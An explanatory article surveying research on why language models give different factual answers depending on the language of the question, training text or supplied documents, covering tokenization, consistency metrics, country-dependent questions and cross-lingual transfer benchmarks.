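# How the language of source material changes a language model's answers about the same facts

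## What it means for an answer to depend on language

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. The same model can answer a factual question correctly in one language and wrongly in another. The causes range from the text the model learned from to the documents a user provides with the question.

Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, asked models which country the Saudi artist Rashed Al Shashai is from. Several answered "Saudi Arabia" when asked in Arabic, but the same models failed in English, Hindi and Swahili. The paper does not name the models in this example. It tested 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download and study internally, with between 1 and 70 billion parameters: versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Phi-3 to Phi-4, along with Orca 2,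 DeepSeek-7B and Mistral-7B. All of these are now old, but newer models show a gap too. Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026), in *NaijaFacts*, asked eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, about British and American official statistics. Average accuracy was 22 to 24 percentage points lower in Yorùbá, a Nigerian language, than in English.

Some answers should differ depending on who is asking. Al Shashai's country of origin is the same for everyone, but the legal drinking age depends on where the user lives. The language of the question only hints at that location, since a language can be spoken in many places. French, for example, is an official language of 29 countries (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026, *Location Not Found*). *XLQA* (2025) calls such questions "locale-sensitive", and a model that gave everyone the same answer to one of them would be wrong for some users.

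### Tokens and training text

Before a model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed list. By OpenAI's rule of thumb, one token of English is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. The ratio can be quite different in other languages because of how developers build the list. They usually use byte-pair encoding, which Churchill and Skiena (2026) illustrate in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* with the string "she shakes shoes". The procedure starts from single characters, joins the most frequent pair of neighbours (here "s" and "h") into a new token, and repeats until the list reaches its planned size. Developers usually run it on text that is mostly English, so most of the joins produce English words and parts of words, while text in many other scripts stays in small fragments.

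Churchill and Skiena measure the result as a tokenization premium, which is the number of tokens a sentence needs in some language divided by the number its English counterpart needs, averaged over 997 translated sentences. The premium for Hindi was 4.83 with the tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It fell to 1.59 with GPT-4o's larger vocabulary, although the premium for Amharic was still 5.91. Later tokenizers do not always have lower premiums. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) gives ratios of 4.46 for Hindi and 9.02 for Burmese for one Qwen3 model. A high premium makes a model slower and more expensive to use and reduces how much text fits into the input, but it does not by itself make an answer wrong.

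Training shows the model a very large amount of text and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts each next token better. Facts enter the weights as a by-product. For example, the model will better predict what follows "Rashed Al Shashai, an artist from" if its weights link the name to Saudi Arabia. If sentences about him are common in Arabic and scarce in Swahili, the model has many chances to learn that link from Arabic text and few from Swahili text.

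Few developers publish how much of their training text is in each language, so this mostly has to be estimated. In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, Takase and Honda (2026) had models generate 100,000 passages each from an empty prompt, identified the language of every passage, and used the resulting shares as a proxy for the training mix. They compared these shares with Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages.

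| Share of text (%) | English | Chinese | Russian | French | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 43.0 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 92.3 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3 | 73.4 | 22.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 3 | 74.9 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

The exact percentages may be off. Takase and Honda checked their method against the published mix of Llama 2 and found rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80 for two sizes of the model, which supports the order of the languages more than the size of each share. Still, small errors can't explain the gap between 43% English on the web and 73% or more in the models, and one of the few disclosed figures is consistent with this. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the report on the trillion-parameter Ling 2.0 model, puts multilingual data, covering about 30 languages, at 4% of the training text.

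Researchers call a language high-resource if a lot of text is available in it, and low-resource if there is little. The terms have little to do with the number of speakers. Afolabi and colleagues note that the languages of Nigeria have tens to hundreds of millions of speakers but make up a very small share of the digital text that models learn from.

### Stored knowledge and supplied documents

Stored knowledge is what a model can answer from its weights alone. Papers often call it parametric knowledge, because weights are also known as parameters. The weights contain no readable list of facts and no record of the language each one came from, so researchers must infer what a model has stored from its answers or from measurements of its internal activity.

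A model can also answer from supplied documents, meaning text that a user or a piece of software places in its input. Retrieval-augmented generation automates this by searching a collection and giving the results to the model. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hauck, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes a fairly typical system built for German source books. The system splits the books into passages of about 500 tokens on average and converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. It converts the question the same way and selects the 30 passages with the most similar vectors. A second model re-scores those 30, and the best three go into the main model's input. The main model then either requests another search or writes its answer.

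A language model that is given a document can still answer from what it learned in training. Aggarwal and colleagues gave Llama-3-70B the statement that George Washington lives in India and asked where he lives; the model rejected the statement and answered that he lived in the United States. This complicates studies of how models read documents, because a correct answer may come from memory. Hauck and colleagues avoided the problem by using books about the fictional world of a German role-playing game, which was too obscure for the model to answer questions about from memory. *Where's Waldo?* (Ki, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used facts dated after each model's training data ended and dropped any question that the model could answer without the documents.

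### The languages in play

"The language of the source" can refer to the language of the text a model learned from or of a document in its input. The question and the answer also each have a language. Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and according to Hauck and colleagues, their training leads them to do this mostly in English, whatever language the user writes in. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) scores the language of the reasoning and the language of the answer separately, since a model can use the user's language in only one of them.

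In principle, a researcher can change any one of these languages without changing the others. The table shows how, using the fact that Al Shashai is from Saudi Arabia as an example.

| Language that changes | What the researcher does | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Trains one copy of a model on text that mentions him only in Arabic, and another on text that mentions him only in English | An English question, with no document |
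| Supplied document | Puts an Arabic biography in the input, then an English translation of it | The model and an English question |
| Question | Asks in Arabic, then in English | The model, the documents and the requested answer language |
| Reasoning | Makes the model reason in Arabic, then in English | An Arabic question, document and answer |
| Answer | Requests the answer in Arabic, then in English | The model and an Arabic question |

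Changing the training text takes the most work of these, because it means training a model. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a small model trained on English and continued its training on Persian text. In the strictest version, they first deleted every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject of any of 500 chosen facts. If the model could then supply such a fact in Persian, it had either learned the fact from English or guessed correctly. The reasoning language is easier to control. Hauck and colleagues instructed their model to reason in German, English or French and began its reasoning with a ready-made sentence in that language, while keeping the question, passages and answer in German.

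In everyday comparisons, someone who asks a question in Arabic and then in English normally gets each reply in the language of the question. The question and answer languages therefore change together, and the reasoning language may change too. Afolabi and colleagues separated the question language from the answer language by asking in a Nigerian language and requesting the reply in English. If a model has the right figure but cannot express it in Yorùbá, it should give it correctly when replying in English.

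### Four kinds of failure

A wrong answer looks much the same from outside whatever produced it, but the remedy depends on the cause.

The model may never have learned the fact. Afolabi and colleagues give the example of Nigeria's total fertility rate in 2023. If that figure was missing from the training text, or too rare for the model to learn, the model will be wrong in both English and Yorùbá, and a better translation of the question will not help. More training text, a larger model, or a document that contains the figure might help.

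Alternatively, the fact is in the weights but the model does not produce it in response to the question. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) offer a way to distinguish this from a fact the model never learned. Their example is the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They use two tasks to test whether a model has encoded the fact. In one, the model sees the original Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer would appear and completes the sentence. In the other, the same passage ends in a direct question. Each task runs eight times, and its score is the number of correct responses divided by the total number of correct and incorrect ones. The fact counts as encoded if the score exceeds 0.5 on either task. The model counts as knowing the fact only if it also scores above 0.5 on each of four ordinary questions,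 which vary the wording and ask for either the venue or the band (where did Oasis first play, and which band first played at the Boardwalk).

Those questions vary wording and direction, not language, but the distinction applies to language too. A model that places Al Shashai in Saudi Arabia when the question is in Arabic, but cannot when it is in English, appears to have the fact without being able to reach it from an English question. The distinction also weakens the inference, from tests like that of Afolabi and colleagues, that a model lacks a fact if it fails in every language. The model would also fail if the fact were stored and none of the questions reached it.

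A model can also reach the fact and then get the last step wrong. Models compute their output in a series of layers. According to *Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), a model often works out the answer in something close to English in the middle layers and converts it into the user's language near the end. In the paper's example about Thailand's main religion, a model asked in Japanese can reach "Buddhism" in the middle layers and still print the wrong Japanese word. Distinguishing this from a failure to reach the fact generally requires looking inside the model, and the Al Shashai example alone does not settle which of the two happened.

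A correct answer does not quite establish that a model has learned the fact. Oji and colleagues warn that a model can get a fact right from shallow cues, for instance by linking a Persian name to an Iranian city. The benchmark by Aggarwal and colleagues pairs each language with one country, and Arabic is paired with Saudi Arabia. A model that guessed "Saudi Arabia" whenever it met an unfamiliar Arabic name in an Arabic question would have passed. Some of what looks like knowledge that a model has in only one language could therefore be correct guesses based on the language of the question.

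Finally, the sources themselves may differ. Wikipedia's language editions, for example, have separate communities of contributors and are not translations of one another. Ki and colleagues distinguish a knowledge gap, where sources in one language contain a fact that sources in another lack, from a knowledge conflict, where they give incompatible versions of a fact. Suppose an Arabic article and an English one gave different birth years for Al Shashai. A model that followed the Arabic article for Arabic speakers and the English article for everyone else would represent both accurately but give the two groups different birth years. Ki and colleagues argue that when the available evidence doesn't settle which version is right, the model should tell users about the gap or conflict, whichever language they ask in.

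## Measuring whether the same fact gets the same answer

To detect these failures, researchers usually ask a model the same questions in two languages and compare the answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with one right answer, in English and then in Swahili. The model gets 45 right in both languages, 35 only in English and 5 only in Swahili. It gets the other 15 wrong in both, and for 6 of those it gives the same wrong answer twice.

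| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in English | All right in English ÷ all questions | 80/100 = 80% |
| Accuracy in Swahili | All right in Swahili ÷ all questions | 50/100 = 50% |
| Agreement | (Right in both + same wrong answer) ÷ all questions | 51/100 = 51% |
| Overlap of correct answers | Right in both ÷ right in at least one | 45/85 = 53% |
| Directional consistency, English to Swahili | Right in both ÷ right in English | 45/80 = 56% |
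| Directional consistency, Swahili to English | Right in both ÷ right in Swahili | 45/50 = 90% |

The simplest measure of cross-lingual consistency is agreement, which counts matching answers whether or not they are right. Directional consistency is the share of questions a model answers correctly in one language that it also answers correctly in another. Switching from Swahili to English keeps 90% of the right answers, but switching from English to Swahili keeps only 56%. *Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) instead reports the share lost. On average, of the claims that models judged correctly in English, they misjudged 15.7% in another language.

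A model can score high on agreement even if most of its answers are wrong. If it gets the same 10 of 100 questions right in both languages and gives matching wrong answers to the other 90, its agreement and its directional consistency both ways are 100%, but its accuracy is 10%. *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Fernández and Bisazza, 2023) reports a milder case, in which BLOOM-3b gave the same wrong answer to one query in English, Spanish and Vietnamese. The paper counts this as consistent because it suggests that the three languages draw on shared stored knowledge. That makes sense for studying how a model stores facts, but anyone deciding whether to rely on the model also needs the accuracy figures.

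### Comparing rankings and distributions

Agreement uses only the model's first choice. Qi and colleagues proposed a score called RankC that compares whole rankings. For a query such as "Steve Jobs worked for", the model ranks a fixed list of candidates in each language, and the list includes Apple, Nintendo, Google and Berlin. P@j is the share of the top j candidates that the two rankings have in common. RankC takes a weighted sum of these shares for each query and averages it over all queries:

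RankC = average over queries of (w₁ × P@1 + w₂ × P@2 + … + w_N × P@N)

wⱼ = e^(−j) ÷ (e^(−1) + e^(−2) + … + e^(−N))

N is the number of candidates. With three candidates, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the first choice counts for most of the score. If the English ranking is Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Greek one is Apple, Microsoft, Google, then P@1 is 1, P@2 is ½ and P@3 is 1, and the score is 0.88. If the Greek ranking is instead Google, Apple, Microsoft, then P@1 is 0, P@2 and P@3 are 1, and the score is 0.33.

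BLOOM-3b's RankC averaged 25% across pairs of 17 languages, not far above the roughly 16% expected from two random orderings of ten candidates. From the smallest of four BLOOM models (560 million parameters) to the largest (3 billion), average accuracy rose from 21% to 26%, but RankC rose by only 2 points.

These models are now very old, and RankC does not suit most current ones. It needs the probability that the model assigns to each candidate, which leading commercial models do not provide, as Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*. Researchers have continued to use RankC for open models, for example in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* (2025).

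An alternative that works with any model is to ask each question many times and compare how often each answer appears. If P and Q are the answer frequencies in two languages and M is their average, the Jensen-Shannon distance is:

D(P, Q) = √( ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M) )

Both sums run over the possible answers. The distance is 0 if the answer frequencies are identical in the two languages and 1 if the languages have no answer in common. For example, the chess champion Boris Spassky held both Russian and French citizenship. If ten English replies all give Russia, while six Spanish replies give Russia and four give France, the distance is 0.49. Comparing only the most frequent answers would show agreement, because Russia is the most frequent in both languages.

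Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, used this measure on four open-weight models, including Gemma 3 12B and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model answered every question ten times at each of two settings of temperature, which controls how random the output is. The average distance between languages ranged from 0.126 for Spanish and Swedish to 0.282 for Bulgarian and Korean. The average was 0.125 for questions about capitals and 0.405 for questions about occupations. Many people have had more than one occupation, so some of that larger distance comes from answers that differ but are both true.

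Small samples also inflate the distance, since two batches of ten replies in the same language would rarely match exactly. Manev argues against sampling noise because the pattern held at both temperatures, but noise would raise the distance at both. The distance between two batches in the same language would be a better baseline.

### Separating consistency from accuracy

Accuracy limits how high or low agreement can be. In the English and Swahili example, the model gets 30 more questions right in English, so on at least 30 questions one answer is right and the other wrong. Agreement therefore cannot exceed 70%. A model with 90% accuracy in each of two languages must be right in both on at least 80% of the questions, so agreement is at least 80%. Almost any change that makes a model more accurate will make it look more consistent, even if it has no other effect.

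Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, separate changes in consistency from changes in accuracy when they compare ways of prompting a model for stored knowledge. They group pairs of answers by whether both, one or neither is right, and measure how often the old method gives consistent answers within each group. They then weight these rates by the group sizes under the new method to get the consistency expected if only accuracy had changed.

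In the example above, the old agreement rates are 100% when both answers are right, 0% when only one is right, and 6/15 = 40% when both are wrong. Suppose a new prompt gets 60 questions right in both languages, 25 in only one and 15 in neither, and produces the same wrong answer in both languages on 9 of those 15. At the old rates, the expected agreement is 60 + 0 + (40% of 15) = 66%, while the actual agreement is 69%. Agreement has risen 18 points from the original 51%, and 15 of those points come from greater accuracy.

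Diskind and colleagues found a similar split in real data. Consistency was 49.8% when models answered directly in the question language and 74.1% when they worked through each question in several languages and the results were combined. The expected figure from the accuracy gain alone was 68.1%, which accounts for about three-quarters of the increase and leaves 6.0 points that did not come from accuracy. In a logistic regression that held the accuracy group fixed, the new method had a coefficient of 0.89, so the odds of a consistent pair were about 2.4 times as high. The models, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are old, but the procedure would work on any model.

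The remaining 6 points are less clearly an improvement. If each question has exactly one right answer, two right answers always match, and a right answer never matches a wrong one. The extra consistency can then come only from pairs of wrong answers, with the model repeating the same mistake in more languages. Some of the extra consistency may also come from the automatic judge, since a language model judged correctness and consistency separately.

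### False alarms

A measured gap between languages can come from the test itself, for example from translation errors. If 5% of the Swahili questions ask something slightly different from the English ones, even a perfect model will appear inconsistent on 5% of them. Manev started from an existing dataset, KLAR, and found translation errors and wrong reference answers in it. To correct these, Manev used only six languages for which a native or near-native reader was available, reviewed every machine-translated entry by hand and compared it with Wikipedia in that language.

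Checking a sample takes less work than checking every question. Campese and Lauriola, in *Exploring Coherence of LLMs in Multilingual Question Answering*, had language models write reworded questions in six languages, then checked 150 in English and 150 in Italian. About 95% of those kept their meaning. The check does not show whether the Chinese, Japanese, German and Vietnamese versions were equally good.

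The same study shows why researchers need a baseline within each language. Qwen3 models were given nine rewordings of each question in one language, and for many questions they got only some of the nine right. Across 11 models, the similarity of answers to reworded questions correlated with accuracy at 0.39, and at 0.64 in English alone. If rewording a question in English can change the answer, some of the difference between English and Italian answers may come from the wording rather than the language.

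Answers also vary when a question is repeated word for word. Suppose a model gives the right answer 70% of the time in each of two languages and rarely repeats a particular error. One reply from each language will match about 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), and so will two replies in the same language. In a test that takes one reply per language, this randomness would look like a large inconsistency between languages.

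Piratla and colleagues studied this with five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked, for example, when the organisation Kreeda Bharti was established, a question drawn from an article that exists only in the Hindi Wikipedia. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly in Hindi (1992) but often gave other years in Hebrew. Across a hundred replies per language, its answers in languages other than Hindi scattered around the right year. If the model could not retrieve the fact from Hebrew at all, its guesses should fall almost anywhere.

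They then drew ten replies per question and pooled them within each language. They estimated that the difference between languages disappeared for about 90% of questions on one benchmark and 95% on another. The 90% figure may be too high because it comes from comparing vectors that represent the text of the replies, and replies that name different years can have very similar vectors. The 95% figure comes from multiple-choice questions and does not have this problem.

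Pooling several replies controls for randomness better than setting the temperature to zero, which can shift the answers. At temperature zero, Gemini 2.5 Flash always dated Kreeda Bharti to 1986, while at the default setting its answers averaged 1991.7. Variation between replies still matters to someone who asks once in Hebrew and gets the wrong year, but it does not prove that the model lacks the fact in Hebrew.

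Multiple-choice questions make scoring easy but can bias the results in either direction. Two independent random guesses among four options match 25% of the time. A model that always chose the first option would give the same answer in every language if the order of the options never changed. Listing the answers also changes the task from recalling a fact to recognising it, which is why Manev dropped KLAR's multiple-choice format and asked open questions. Where a study needs options, shuffling them keeps a preference for the first option from inflating agreement, but the task still tests recognition.

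Grading answers to open questions requires deciding whether "Catholicism" matches "Christianity", or whether two spellings refer to the same person. Most studies use another language model as the judge. If the judge wrongly rejects 5% of correct Swahili answers and no English ones, a model with 80% accuracy in both languages will appear to score only 76% in Swahili. Piratla and colleagues checked their judge by hand and found that it made slightly more errors outside English. They therefore repeated part of the analysis on questions whose answer is a year, about 18% of one benchmark, because a simple program can extract and check the year. This avoids the need for a judge model, but it only works for facts that can be checked this way.

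Other studies check a sample of verdicts. Diskind and colleagues checked 100 and report that the judge was correct. If the sample was spread evenly over their 17 languages, it included about six verdicts per language, too few to reveal that the judge is somewhat weaker in one of them. Adding a second judge helps catch errors that only the first makes, but both may be weak in the same languages.

### Questions whose answer depends on the country

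Agreement between languages is the wrong goal for questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the legal drinking age. Mor-Lan and colleagues built LocQA, a test set of 44 such questions in 12 languages, on subjects such as the emergency number, the retirement age and the date of the constitution. Human annotators answered each question for 49 combinations of language and country, for a total of 2,156 answers.

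The questions never name a country, so the language is the only clue to which one is meant. Translators had to avoid adding other clues. In Hebrew, for instance, they used the general word for a parliament instead of "Knesset", which would have pointed to Israel. Each of the 32 models received only the question, with no instructions or answer options, and a judge model identified which countries' answers appeared in the reply. The judge agreed with human annotators on 92% of a sample of 80, and a second judge model produced almost the same US bias scores (a correlation of 0.99).

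Counting US answers is not enough to show a bias, because some countries share them. LocQA gives 21 as the drinking age in Indonesia, for example, the same as in the United States. The researchers therefore subtract the matches that they would expect anyway:

US bias = share of replies that include the US answer − average share of the language's countries where that answer is also correct

The bias score is this value averaged over the 11 languages other than English. Across all models, replies included the US answer 50% of the time, against an expected 26%, which gives a bias of 0.24. The bias ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4. The other models included GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so the results describe systems from around the end of 2025.

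Most of these replies did not replace the local answer with the American one. In 17.5% of replies, the model gave a correct local answer and added the US one. Asked in Korean for "my" international phone code, one model listed the codes for Korea, the United States and Japan. In another 8.7%, the answer was valid in the United States and in some countries that speak the language. For example, 911 is a correct answer to a question in Spanish about the emergency number if the user is in Mexico, but not in Spain. Replies that left out the local answer entirely are the most harmful, but they made up only 6.5% of replies, much less than the headline figure of 50% might suggest. In one of them, a model answered a French question about "the constitution" with the date of the American one.

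Mor-Lan and colleagues also measured which countries are overrepresented in models' answers within a language. In Spanish, models gave the answers for Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States more often than those countries' share of the test set would predict, and the answers for Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador less often. Representation tended to be higher for countries with more speakers, but population explained only about 41% of the variation.

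To find the source of the bias towards US answers, the researchers compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. A base model is trained only to predict text, and instruction tuning trains it further to respond to requests. Both versions received the same three sample questions, such as "What is 2+2?", so that the base models would answer in the expected format. In every model family, instruction tuning increased the US bias. It also tended to reduce the imbalance between countries that share a language.

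Tuned models probably show more US bias because they list more answers. The increase in valid answers per question correlated at 0.95 with the increase in US bias. Mor-Lan and colleagues conclude that tuned models cover several countries to be helpful and habitually include the United States. That seems plausible, but the bias score rises whenever a longer list happens to include the US answer, and there is no equivalent score for another foreign country. A matching score for Japan or Brazil would help show how much of the increase is specific to the United States and how much comes from longer lists.

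The researchers repeated the test with the country named in the prompt to remove the ambiguity, as in "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?". Among models with more than 70% accuracy, the more accurate ones gave US answers in a larger share of their mistakes (a correlation of 0.64).

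## Facts learned in one language and asked for in another

Consistency scores do not show which language a model learned a fact in. A model that correctly names the capital of France in English and Swahili may have seen the answer in both languages during training. To test whether a model can recall a fact in languages other than the one it learned it in, researchers need facts that appear in only one language in its training data.

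### Facts from a single Wikipedia

Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025), in *ECLEKTIC*, looked for such facts in Wikipedia. For example, the German edition had an article about Tobias Meister, who usually dubs Brad Pitt into German, but the editions in 11 other languages did not. A model has therefore probably learned about Meister mainly from German text. If it can name him when asked in Korean who dubs Pitt into German, it has transferred the fact between languages.

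To build the ECLeKTic benchmark, researchers sampled 100 articles per language from a July 2023 copy of Wikipedia in 12 languages. Each article had no equivalent in the other 11 languages and had at least 100 views that year. Gemini wrote a question and answer from the first ten sentences of each article. Annotators discarded questions that made sense only alongside the article, and questions about science or other general knowledge, which a model could have learned in any language. They also added context that a foreign reader would lack, such as specifying the Israeli version of the show in a Hebrew question about "Survivor". The questions were then machine-translated, and a second group of annotators corrected the translations and dropped questions that did not work in translation, such as those about the meaning of a word. This left 384 questions, from 16 in German to 64 in Hindi, each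 available in all 12 languages.

The benchmark has two scores. Overall success is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly in both the source language and a second language. The transfer score is the share of questions answered correctly in the source language that the model also answers correctly in the second language. Suppose a model answers 200 of the 384 questions correctly in their source languages, and 120 of those 200 correctly in Korean. Its overall success in Korean is 120/384, or 31%, and its transfer score is 120/200, or 60%.

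| Model | Overall success (%) | Transfer score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 41.6 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4o | 38.8 | 67.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.6 | 62.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.4 | 60.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.7 | 40.3 |
| Mistral Nemo | 7.1 | 38.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.8 | 23.5 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 1.6 | 17.2 |

Larger models did better on both scores, but mostly because they had learned more facts. In the Qwen 2.5 series, the transfer score rose quickly up to 14 billion parameters. A model more than five times that size scored only about 7 points higher, while overall success kept rising.

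For Gemini 2.0 Pro, transfer varied widely with the languages involved, from 23.5% (Portuguese to Japanese) to 100% (German to Indonesian). The 100% figure rests on very few facts, because there were only 16 German questions and the model did poorly on them even in German. Still, transfer was generally high among the seven languages written in the Latin alphabet. Indonesian did about as well as the other six despite being unrelated to them, which suggests that a shared alphabet matters more than a common origin. Transfer also depended on direction, averaging 78.6% from Hindi to other languages but only 59.6% from other languages to Hindi.

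All of this assumes that a fact missing from a language's Wikipedia is also rare in the rest of that language's training text. That will sometimes be wrong, because the training text could include an English film forum that discusses Meister. Goldman and colleagues repeated the test with 964 questions from popular articles that were missing from at least one of the 12 Wikipedias, and the eight models ranked in the same order by overall success. This shows that the results do not depend on obscure topics, but it does little to support the assumption, since popular topics are more likely to appear in other languages elsewhere on the web.

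### Scores of newer models

In *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) ran ECLeKTic on 20 model configurations and found that the transfer score, like agreement, falls when a model's answers vary from one reply to the next. If a model gets a question right half the time in German and half the time in Korean, the transfer score is 50%, even though the model is equally good in both languages.

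Their alternative is the Hardness Adjusted Transfer (HAT) score. They asked every question ten times in each language and fitted a straight line, starting at zero, that predicts the success rate in other languages from the success rate in the source language. The score is the slope of that line:

HAT = Σ (s × t) ÷ Σ s²

Here s is a question's success rate in its source language, t is its average success rate in the other languages, and both sums run over all questions. If the HAT score is 80%, a model that always answers a question correctly in the source language should answer it correctly about 80% of the time in the other languages. In the German and Korean example, the HAT score is 100%.

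| Model | Accuracy in source language (%) | Accuracy in other languages (%) | Transfer score (%) | HAT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.5 | 60.5 | 78.0 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.5 | 45.2 | 67.0 | 73.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.8 | 44.1 | 70.0 | 74.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.9 | 44.5 | 66.0 | 81.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 28.1 | 22.6 | 55.3 | 68.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27.8 | 25.4 | 61.0 | 82.2 |
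| GPT-OSS-20B | 19.6 | 18.0 | 53.5 | 80.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.4 | 4.6 | 32.1 | 48.2 |

The source-language column is the accuracy in other languages plus the gap the paper reports. The study covers no closed OpenAI models or Gemini Pro models, and it predates the strongest models of late 2026. Its prompts and judges differ from those of Goldman and colleagues, so small differences between the two tables mean little.

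The transfer score can be misleading. GPT-OSS-20B's average accuracy is only 1.6 points lower in other languages than in the source language, even though its transfer score of 53.5% seems to imply that nearly half of its facts are lost between languages. Many of the questions counted as failed transfers are probably ones the model would also have got wrong on a second attempt in the source language. It may also have learned some of these facts from other languages, despite the design of the benchmark.

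Bajpai and colleagues conclude that progress on ECLeKTic has stalled, which seems a little too pessimistic. When they divided the models by whether their training data ended before January 2025, the median HAT score was 65% for the older group and 75% for the newer one. The difference disappeared when they let an algorithm decide which newer models to group with the older ones. On two reasoning benchmarks, covering school mathematics and academic multiple-choice questions, the newer group did clearly better under both methods.

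Script also mattered only for facts. On ECLeKTic, the average HAT score was 79.1% between languages that share a script and 61.7% between languages that do not. On the reasoning benchmarks, the difference was less than 2 points. A mathematics problem contains everything needed to solve it, while a factual question requires the model to connect a name with what it has stored about it, possibly under another spelling.

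### Facts about a country, asked in its language and in others

Aggarwal and colleagues, whose example of Rashed Al Shashai appeared earlier, wrote roughly 800 questions on the cities, artists, athletes, landmarks, festivals and politicians of 13 countries. Each question asks the model to name the country and exists in 13 languages, one associated with each country. The study compares a model's error rate on "home" facts, such as a Nepali city asked about in Nepali, with its error rate on all other combinations of country and language.

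It turns these two error rates, h for home facts and f for foreign ones, into scores between 0 and 1:

Factual recall = 3/2 × (1 ÷ (h + f + 1) − 1/3)

Transferability = 2 × (1 ÷ (|h − f| + 1) − 1/2)

The combined score, X-FaKT, is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. This matters because a model that got everything wrong would have perfect transferability.

| Model | Error on home facts (%) | Error on foreign facts (%) | Recall | Transferability | X-FaKT |
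|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 2.4 | 9.9 | 0.835 | 0.862 | 0.848 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 4.2 | 16.5 | 0.742 | 0.783 | 0.762 |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.6 | 25.8 | 0.649 | 0.651 | 0.650 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 17.0 | 45.3 | 0.424 | 0.559 | 0.483 |
| Phi-3-4B | 42.5 | 78.0 | 0.181 | 0.477 | 0.262 |

All 14 models made more errors on foreign facts, and the difference was statistically significant for each. Error rates were highest for foreign facts in low-resource languages, averaging 53.9%, compared with 29.8% for foreign facts in high-resource languages. Asking about a fact outside its home language raised the error rate by a similar amount in each group, 26 percentage points for high-resource languages and 24 for medium- and low-resource languages.

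Script also mattered. Swahili and Turkish are low-resource languages in the study's classification, but both use the Latin alphabet, and their error rates were close to those of medium-resource languages. Models also made similar errors in Hindi and Nepali, which share a script, and in Russian and Ukrainian. Some errors came from misread names. Llama-3-70B correctly placed Dijon in France when asked in English, but when asked in Hindi, it mistook the city's name for part of "Rio de Janeiro" and answered Brazil.

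The home advantage is probably smaller than these figures suggest. A model that guesses the country from the language of the question, as described earlier, gets home facts right and foreign facts wrong, which widens the gap. The study also could not measure how often each fact appeared in each language in a model's training text, because that requires control over the text.

### Teaching a model invented facts

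Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, obtained that control by making facts up, for example "Cultramive is a company that sells silver-plated bicycles". They trained models from scratch on equal amounts of English and Arabic, and mixed in documents that stated 2,048 invented facts in varied wording. A fact appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in English, and also 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in Arabic. This gives 16 combinations, with 128 facts in each. The trained model then answered multiple-choice questions about the facts in both languages, and the researchers fitted the following equation:

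accuracy in English = a + b₁ × (times seen in English) + b₂ × (times seen in Arabic)

The ratio b₂/b₁ measures how much reading a fact once in Arabic helps a model answer a question in English, relative to reading it once in English. The final result is the average of this ratio and the equivalent ratio for Arabic questions, with the two languages swapped. A result of 100% would mean the language of the text makes no difference.

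A model with 360 million parameters scored 0.9%. At that rate, reading a fact 1,000 times in Arabic helps with an English question about as much as reading it 9 times in English. An English–Russian model scored 1.9%, and a model with 7 billion parameters scored 5.9%. Accuracy rises more slowly at high counts than a straight line would, so the percentages are rough, but all three are very low. Training on two languages made the models slightly better at predicting text than training on one half of the data alone, but it hardly improved their knowledge of these facts.

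Arabic and English differ in grammar, script and much else, so this result does not identify the cause. Gaber and colleagues therefore trained models on two copies of English that differed only in the number assigned to each token, so that "bicycle" in one copy and "bicycle" in the other were unrelated symbols to the model. The score was −2.6%, which is effectively zero given the noise in the estimate, and scaling up to 7 billion parameters did not help. Having no tokens in common was enough to stop the models from using facts learned in one copy to answer questions in the other.

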